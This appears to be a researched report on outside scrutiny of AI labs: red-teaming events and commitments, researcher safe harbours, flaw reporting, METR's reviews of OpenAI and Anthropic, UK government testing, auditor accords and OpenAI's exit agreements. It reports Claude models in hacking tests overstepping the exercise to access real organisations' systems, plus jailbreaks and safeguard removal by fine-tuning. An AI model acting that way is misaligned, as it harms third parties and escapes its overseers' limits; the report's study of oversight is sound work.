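The event almost did not happen, according to one of its organisers in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. AI Village, a group of machine-learning and security specialists who run events at DEF CON, had interested a few companies in the idea in 2022. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people posted thousands of examples of its harmful answers online. The companies' lawyers and publicists thought AI Village would do the same, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had given up. They revived the plan after a successful trial with college students in March, and the companies signed up once the White House's science office backed it.

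Public criticism had therefore made the companies less willing to admit outsiders, at least at first. The companies agreed to take part only if the organisers concealed which company had made each model and waited six months before disclosing the faults.

The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* records 17,469 conversations between participants and the models, and 2,702 submissions. ITPro Today reported when the results came out in 2024 that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies. The organisers had already seen how unpredictable a model could be in a trial run, when someone told an open-source model the ages of their three children and it replied with a detailed story about a kidnapping.

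The companies said they would use the data to make their systems safer, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Meta's head of engineering for responsible AI expected to learn about failures that would surprise the company. But AI Village's history of the event does not mention any fault that a company later fixed. The organisers concealed the models' names, so readers of the results, unlike readers of the Gender Shades audits, could not compare companies or check whether a particular model had improved.

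The report on the event was not fully independent. Staff from Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were tested, helped write it, and all the event's partners received it in advance for review. The authors said they had conducted the analysis independently, according to OODA Loop.

A second event in 2024 put more emphasis on reporting flaws to the people who could fix them. Participants practised this on a single model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

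### Promises to governments

In July 2023, shortly before the hackers met in Las Vegas, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on a broader set of eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The first commitment in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* was to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Companies would draw on independent experts and pay attention to five kinds of risk where relevant:

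- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- hacking
- the use of tools, including control of physical equipment
- a model's ability to copy itself
- harm to society, such as discrimination

The companies also promised to publish their red-teaming procedures. They committed to rewarding outsiders who report faults they find after release, or to extending their existing *bug bounties*, which pay people who report security flaws, to cover AI systems.

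The promises applied only to new models more powerful than existing ones, and they did not specify how much testing was enough or who counted as independent. The law firm Slaughter and May noted at the time that the companies would already be red-teaming their models before release. The promises probably made an existing practice public more than they created a new one.

In May 2024, 16 companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Some had also made the White House commitments, but the group included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. They again promised internal and external red-teaming, this time for "severe and novel threats", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

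The main addition was a safety framework, which each company was to publish before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not keep a model below that level, it would not develop or deploy it. The Seoul text also included the promise to be open about outside testers that came up in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

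Many companies missed the deadline or published less than they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework, including ten of the original signatories, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM and Samsung had published other documents instead, and the other six had not published a framework.

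Several companies had started publishing frameworks in September 2023, before they were asked to at the Seoul summit. The summit probably led others to follow, because it gave them a public deadline and groups such as the Midas Project something to check. Approaching legal deadlines may have been a bigger reason for the later frameworks.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

A year after the White House announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested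 for the ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and that this ability could be an early sign of self-copying.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked more systematically. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by 31 December 2024. Two scorers, as with the transparency index, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

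The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI had the highest, 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple had the lowest, 13.3 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which would allow a thief to run a copy of it. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that figure gives full marks to Palantir, one of the 11 companies at zero.)

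The average for red-teaming was 35 percent. Wang and colleagues published the separate scores in a longer version of the paper.

| What a company had to show | Number credited | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | 8 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Red-teaming for all the listed risks | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |

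Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce scored zero on all three. The study measured what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have done red-teaming. Adobe, for example, tested its image generator, Firefly, but received no credit because it had not made clear which risks it tested for.

Conversely, a company could get full marks for rushed work. OpenAI scored 100 percent on red-teaming, although the *Washington Post* had reported, according to Transformer, that the company hurried through internal tests of its GPT-4o model in a week. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for useful steps even when their other actions worked against the commitment.

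Secrecy is a better excuse for some low scores than for others. Companies promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures, but never to publish details of how they protect model weights, which might help a thief steal them. If a new model was powerful enough for the commitments to apply, a company that tested it thoroughly but published nothing would have broken that part of the promise.

The scores for outside reporting may be too harsh. Companies averaged 34.4 percent, and eight scored zero. The White House text allowed a company either to set up new rewards or to add AI to an existing bounty programme, but Wang and colleagues counted these as two separate indicators. A company that did only one scored 50 percent, although it had arguably kept its promise. Half the companies had done at least the minimum required by the wording of the commitment.

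The commitments probably did not cause most of the good scores. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers scored them, so the extra two months are unlikely to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices were already closer to the commitments, but they had no scores from before July 2023 to check this against.

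### The campaign for a safe harbour

Companies' terms of service also hindered outside testing. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a convincing scam email, to see whether it refuses, may be breaking the terms. The company could close the researcher's account or even sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that the product plagiarised existing images, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. Researchers also feared lawsuits under American anti-hacking and copyright law. OpenAI had argued, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's tests of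 its model amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two kinds of protection. One, a *legal safe harbour*, is a promise not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith. Many technology companies already made this promise to people looking for ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Longpre and colleagues wanted the promise to cover research into any undesirable model behaviour, including hate speech and dangerous advice. They also objected that Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

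A *technical safe harbour*, which would protect researchers' accounts, is harder to provide because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts. In return, researchers would report faults promptly, respect other users' privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A criminal could not meet these conditions, so companies could still punish misuse.

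In March 2024, the researchers released the paper with an open letter. The letter gained more than 350 signatures, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.

After reading an early draft of the letter, OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", according to Longpre and colleagues, who were campaigning for such protections. They added that the scope of the protection was still somewhat unclear. The change matched what they had asked for, and OpenAI made it before the letter put any public pressure on the company. This is the clearest evidence in the history of red-teaming promises that an outside proposal changed a company's rules.

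The evidence from other companies is weaker. Cohere's terms allowed adversarial tests, but the company did not explicitly promise legal protection, and Longpre and colleagues did not claim to have influenced the policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's August 2024 announcement that it was expanding a bounty programme for model safety. The announcement came five months after the letter, but Anthropic had also promised the White House a year earlier that it would reward people who reported unsafe behaviour. The expansion may have resulted from the letter, the promise, or neither.

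Most of the restrictions seem to have stayed in place. In a later policy brief for Stanford HAI, the letter's organisers wrote that companies still did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to US national security. In 2026, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues still thought it essential to have safe harbours for good-faith researchers.

### A common system for reporting flaws

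Even a researcher with legal protection needs somewhere to send a finding. The same flaw often affects several companies' models, but a researcher may tell only one of them, or nobody. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a proposal by 34 authors, some of them from Google and Microsoft. Researchers would fill in a standard report describing the flaw, the system, and how to reproduce the flaw. A new coordination centre would send the report to every affected company and decide how long to wait before making it public.

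The authors also wanted bounties to cover more than security. A company might pay for a report that its chatbot leaked a password, for example, but ignore one about bad mental health advice. Nearly two years after the White House commitments, according to Longpre and Appel, companies that included AI in their bounty programmes often still limited them to security flaws.

Longpre then helped build a reporting tool, FLARE-AI. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some AI researchers did not know the companies' systems existed. One form, from the security organisation MITRE, had 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's had seven. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and the team found little evidence that AI companies passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same fault.

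FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the user to the proper authorities, because possessing the material even as evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, the user answers at least six questions and can send the finished report to several companies, government agencies and public databases at once.

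By June 2026, companies had done more to help with the flaw-reporting tool than to change their own practices. Nine people from seven AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had commented on early versions, and several of the organisations consulted had agreed to receive its reports. The researchers wrote that "flaw reporting for AI is not working at present." Their tool was still a demonstration, and they had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes.

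### Finding faults or reassuring the public

Outside testers do find faults, and Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues list many examples. Researchers got past models' safeguards by writing in less common languages, and they found that the same text could trick models from several companies. They also removed safeguards with companies' own *fine-tuning* tools, which let customers train a model further on new examples.

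Critics doubt that the companies' promises lead to enough red-teaming, or to fixes for the problems it finds. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Transformer that companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. "We don't actually know the results of their red teaming," he said. Reassurance may have been part of the purpose, since the White House text lists "ensuring public confidence in AI" among the reasons for red-teaming, along with better products and national security. Those aims are compatible if the tests are good, but the public has little way to tell a thorough test from a superficial one. After the DEF CON event, CyberScoop described AI red-teaming as "essentially undefined", with few standards.

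A short test can miss a serious fault. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations. A team that holds 100 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the fault, even though it would appear about 1,000 times in a million conversations with the public. The DEF CON participants averaged nearly 2,200 conversations per model, which would cut the chance of missing it to about 11 percent. Real testers are more likely to find a fault than these figures suggest if they know where to look, but less likely if it appears only in situations nobody thought to try.

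Having many testers is not enough, because some faults are hard to find through a chat window. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues quote an argument by Friedler and others that outside red-teamers need "full and transparent access to the system in question". A company could truthfully advertise external red-teaming even if it gave hundreds of testers only an afternoon each.

To show that red-teaming had made a product safer, a company would have to publish the faults that testers found and let outsiders repeat the tests after the repairs. In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish the results of adversarial tests, but not to report which faults they had fixed. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 16 companies had published their results.

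## Outside reviewers invited in by the labs

AI labs sometimes show outside reviewers unpublished evidence, such as draft reports, training details and test records, and ask for comments. These reviewers can find faults that nobody could find by chatting with the model, but the company usually chooses the question, selects the evidence, checks the review before publication and decides which recommendations to follow. In the best-documented case, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations before releasing a model in August 2025. The nonprofit METR has since gained much deeper access to Anthropic, which can no longer veto METR's conclusions but can still remove much of the evidence behind them.

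### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August 2025 as *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI can close the account of a customer who misuses ChatGPT, but it cannot recall a downloaded model. An attacker could train the model further to remove its safeguards or improve its knowledge of, say, viruses.

Before the release, OpenAI itself trained versions of the larger model to comply with dangerous requests and to do well at biology or hacking. It then checked whether they reached "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

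Three outside parties reviewed the method: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they saw an early draft of the paper on the experiments and unpublished details of the data and tests. They also had an hour to question the people who wrote the paper.

OpenAI set narrow limits on what reviewers could recommend. According to METR (2025), they could suggest extra tests or better ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, but only if OpenAI could carry out the suggestion within 14 business days. That would have excluded, for example, a months-long laboratory trial with volunteers. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

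### Which recommendations OpenAI followed

OpenAI acted on nine of the 12 recommendations that reviewers marked urgent, but on only two of the other 10. Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model reads about a failed laboratory experiment and has to work out what went wrong.

| Recommendation | Followed? | What OpenAI did, or why it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are reliable | Yes | Added a similar test based on procedures that are not available online |
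| Train the attack version on material closer to ProtocolQA | Yes | Added laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors |
| Separate refusals from genuine inability | Yes | Reported refusals separately, before and after the extra training |
| Give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best | No | Had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to judge whether a model is dangerous | No | The test gave a warning sign that no other test did |
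| Estimate how far an open model could fill in for a closed model that refuses | No | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions |

In the model card, OpenAI explains why it rejected the three urgent recommendations but does not list the other eight it turned down. METR says OpenAI privately explained why it had rejected some of METR's suggestions.

The totals are not exact. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and says OpenAI reported following nine of them, but METR itself counted eight followed and one partly addressed. By either count, OpenAI followed about half of METR's recommendations. METR marked six of its recommendations as urgent, which leaves six urgent ones for the other reviewers, who seem to have made only five recommendations in all. OpenAI probably divided or labelled some recommendations differently.

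OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had already beaten experts on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, could decide whether a later model counted as dangerous. OpenAI had two expert baselines for that test, a median score of 42 percent and a "consensus" score of 54 percent. If a model scored 48 percent, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI would consider it as good as the experts. OpenAI told METR that it decided through "a holistic process", and later said that it had internal thresholds but did not share them.

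METR published its account 11 weeks after the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage, which compared the published paper with an earlier draft, because it considers such drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same. But the passage concerned OpenAI's response to the recommendation on criteria, which readers had the most reason to want details about.

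OpenAI had similar rights over METR's report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR said that cutting material from the report, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, had not affected its conclusions or tone. He considered the arrangement reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

The gpt-oss reviewers almost certainly caused changes, because OpenAI listed the changes and attributed them to the reviewers' recommendations. The changes improved the tests and how OpenAI reported them. OpenAI's internal safety group still concluded that the attack versions fell short of High capability, and the company released the model.

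### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has invited METR back several times, usually to review reports in which the company argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions and agreed. Anthropic published METR's review together with one by its own staff.

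In early 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the second version. The first review may have prompted some of the revisions, but Anthropic could also have had its own reasons. METR found the evidence in the March version generally clear but still wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

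METR also had information that the public did not. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Preparing evidence for METR also exposed a setup error in hacking tests of Claude models. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the error left the models connected to the internet, and in three incidents they gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test records for them.

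In August, Anthropic staff gathering records to share with METR found a set that the earlier search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Preparing records for METR led to this wider search without METR having to criticise anything.

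METR's most critical review, published on 20 October 2026, concerned *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. If they are right, the risk will grow as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

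The reviewers considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### From a veto to redactions

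Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the October review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

Five days before the review came out, Anthropic had announced different terms for future work. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions but kept the right to redact some sensitive findings.

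METR had previously suggested placing an observer inside a lab, so outsiders can claim some credit for the idea. The October review probably had little influence, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised such access in September. By then, the hacking incidents had embarrassed the company, and later that month Anthropic signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

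METR published its first two assessments based on the deeper access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

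| | gpt-oss review, 2025 | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Assessment of AI research, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether OpenAI's tests would reveal dangerous abilities | Whether one section of Anthropic's report was sound | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Evidence | Draft paper, data details and test records | Anthropic's internal report | Extensive unpublished data |
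| Company's control over publication | Approval required | Veto and redaction | Redaction of unpublished information |
| What the company removed | One passage | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic made large redactions in November, but METR had also seen far more, and the facts that best show how quickly a lab is advancing are also useful to its rivals. The redactions therefore do not necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Still, readers largely have to trust METR that the conclusion follows from the evidence.

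### Whether METR can hold Anthropic to account

SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify reviewers with such ties, that METR had too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave the reviewers. Amodei had compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors answer to a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss.

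Anthropic's new policy addresses part of this objection by stating that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR also published a harsh assessment of the company's report while Anthropic still had a veto, which counts against the suspicion that METR will simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. But the policy doesn't give METR the power to delay a model, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be careful about how it criticises the company.

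In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argued that it was premature to concentrate on audits. She noted that there were no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely made safety claims precise enough to verify. If reviewers and companies had to rely on judgement, she wanted more of the evidence made public so that other researchers could challenge it.

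Her argument applies most strongly to overall verdicts such as "the risk is low". Reviewers can already check narrower claims, such as whether a search for incidents covered all the relevant records. Anthropic's first search missed some. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made the related point to TechCrunch that reviewers need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter, since it was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

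### Testing by the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute is more independent of a lab than a reviewer who works under the lab's terms. On 4 August 2026, it published an unflattering report on Claude Mythos 5. The institute had given the model an exercise in hacking a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

The institute's setup contributed to the problem. It had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its usual practice at the time, and ran the tests without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic investigated the model's behaviour and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October, on the same day as an independent report.

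However, the institute can test unreleased models only if companies share them, and the Trump administration had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October 2026 that the administration had reversed this decision, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The newspaper's account does not date the original request, so it is unclear which models it affected.

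The request set a company's promises to Britain against its own government's wishes, so a lab that withheld a model would not necessarily have been trying to avoid scrutiny. The reversal allows companies to cooperate with the institute again, but does not oblige them to.

### The agreement to hire auditors

American policy was also moving towards private auditors. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

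Outside researchers had asked for much more. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by a group that included METR staff, proposed regular audits of whole companies. Auditors would examine how a lab tested its products, used models internally, protected them from theft and made decisions about safety. They would choose their own methods and have access to training processes, internal records and staff. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, but the public might see only a redacted version.

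The proposal set out four levels of assurance, based on how much auditors could verify for themselves. The group recommended level 1, which matched the best existing practice, as a minimum for all developers of advanced models. It recommended that leading companies soon reach level 2, at which auditors would see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company more broadly. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for levels 3 and 4 did not yet exist.

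METR's arrangement at Anthropic has moved towards level 2. The gpt-oss review was much narrower because OpenAI supplied the evidence and limited the reviewers to its tests of one model. A company could hire an auditor by 31 December and still allow only a review that narrow.

It is uncertain how much the January proposal influenced the accord. Both called for outside auditors, but between the two, a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved had made safety more urgent. According to Cotra, leading researchers and executives were calling for slower development and discussing whether outside evaluators could verify that companies had kept their promises.

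The first auditors may start work without a common standard for judging companies' internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The January proposal also called for accreditation and a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the one that oversees company accountants in the United States.

Each company will hire its own auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that the proposal tried to prevent. The proposal recommended standard contracts, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people moved between auditing and industry. It also called for new ways of paying auditors, and the trial of environmental audits suggests that this could make a practical difference.

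## Former employees, leaks and the right to speak

Employees come across evidence that a company may not show to outside reviewers, but their contracts may forbid them to talk about it, even after they leave. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat within a week and released most former employees from the promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published policies on how staff can raise concerns, partly because of campaigners and partly because of new laws.

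### What the exit agreements threatened

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that *vests* (is earned) over time. For many, the vested equity was worth millions of dollars. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), the company had asked departing employees since at least 2017 to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for any damages OpenAI suffered, with no upper limit.

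Signatories had to keep the agreement itself secret, so outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for a lack of complaints.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

### From the first report to the release

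On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox described the agreement, which she had seen, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). Several senior people had just left OpenAI, and she gave the agreement as the reason no former employee was explaining the departures.

On Saturday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an apology. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said OpenAI was already changing its exit documents.

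On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published a second report based on leaked documents. Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity, as Gizmodo noted. His signature made his denial harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. The documents also contradicted the idea that the threat was forgotten legal text. In two cases, departing employees had only seven days to sign, according to extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. When one man declined and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him it could stop him from selling it.

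On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from the standard papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). An executive who had negotiated a mutual clause, in which the company also promised not to criticise them, could still not criticise OpenAI.

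### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

OpenAI released former employees from their agreements six days after the first report and apologised for the terms Vox had described. Altman's remark about changes already under way suggests that future leavers might have received better terms anyway. But the company did not release people who had already signed until after the leaks, so Piper and her sources deserve most of the credit for that.

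The evidence was unusually hard for OpenAI to dispute because it came from the company's own contracts. Amazon, by contrast, could argue that the ACLU had tested its face-recognition software at the wrong setting.

OpenAI also had to reassure its current employees, who would face the same papers when they left, with a large part of their pay at risk. An AI lab can ignore a campaigner more easily than researchers whom its rivals would like to hire. Bloomberg reported that some employees objected to linking the clause to their shares, and OpenAI told both current and former staff about the change.

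Backing down was also easy. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, so it lost no revenue by withdrawing it, and it did not have to retrain a model or delay a product. Pi and colleagues had found the same combination of a clear harm and an easy alternative in the disputes that ended fastest.

### What the release left in place

It was difficult to tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, but by about the start of June only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. Some possible signatories held senior jobs at organisations that test or regulate AI, including Apollo Research and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. The post invited anyone who was free of the agreement to say so, which would make other people's silence more informative.

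The count of five was probably far too low. In a comment on the post, a former employee said that OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so they had asked permission before mentioning it. People who had left later received a broader message stating that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement".

The clause may also have mattered less than it seemed. Another signatory, who by then worked at METR, had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism and had never worried about losing money. That person thought ordinary confidentiality agreements, informal pressure from labs and researchers' wish to appear neutral did more to keep people quiet. OpenAI did not remove its confidentiality agreements in May 2024.

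The change appears to have lasted. In November 2025, OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index survey that it used non-disparagement clauses only in specific mutual agreements. In October 2026, David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, published an essay criticising the company's culture and calling for safety standards like those for nuclear power, according to WBHP's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Under the old exit terms, such criticism could have cost a former employee a large sum.

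### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the release, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Seven were former OpenAI employees, four were current ones, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all the current OpenAI employees.

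The signatories argued that staff were among the few people who could hold labs to account while governments did not. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal act. An engineer who believed a new model could help someone make a weapon might have no violation to report.

The letter made four requests. OpenAI met some of them, wholly or in part, by October, when it published a policy on raising concerns.

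| Request to AI companies | OpenAI's position in October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it through vested equity | Mostly met in May, before the letter; mutual agreements remained |
| Give staff a verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Anonymous hotline; some reports passed to a board committee; staff free to contact regulators; no independent expert body named |
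| Let staff raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets | No such right in the policy |
| Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | No such promise in the policy |

The letter did not prompt the hotline, which OpenAI had already opened in April. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, gave the company credit for dropping the non-disparagement clauses but said employees might still fear dismissal and lawsuits, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

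Anthropic had not suffered a similar leak, but it also publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). This came a month after the letter, so it is plausible that the letter and OpenAI's embarrassment contributed.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

The open letter concerned risks that might not involve breaking the law, but other OpenAI whistleblowers argued that the company's contracts were illegal. In June 2024, they complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, they alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government reward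 for doing so.

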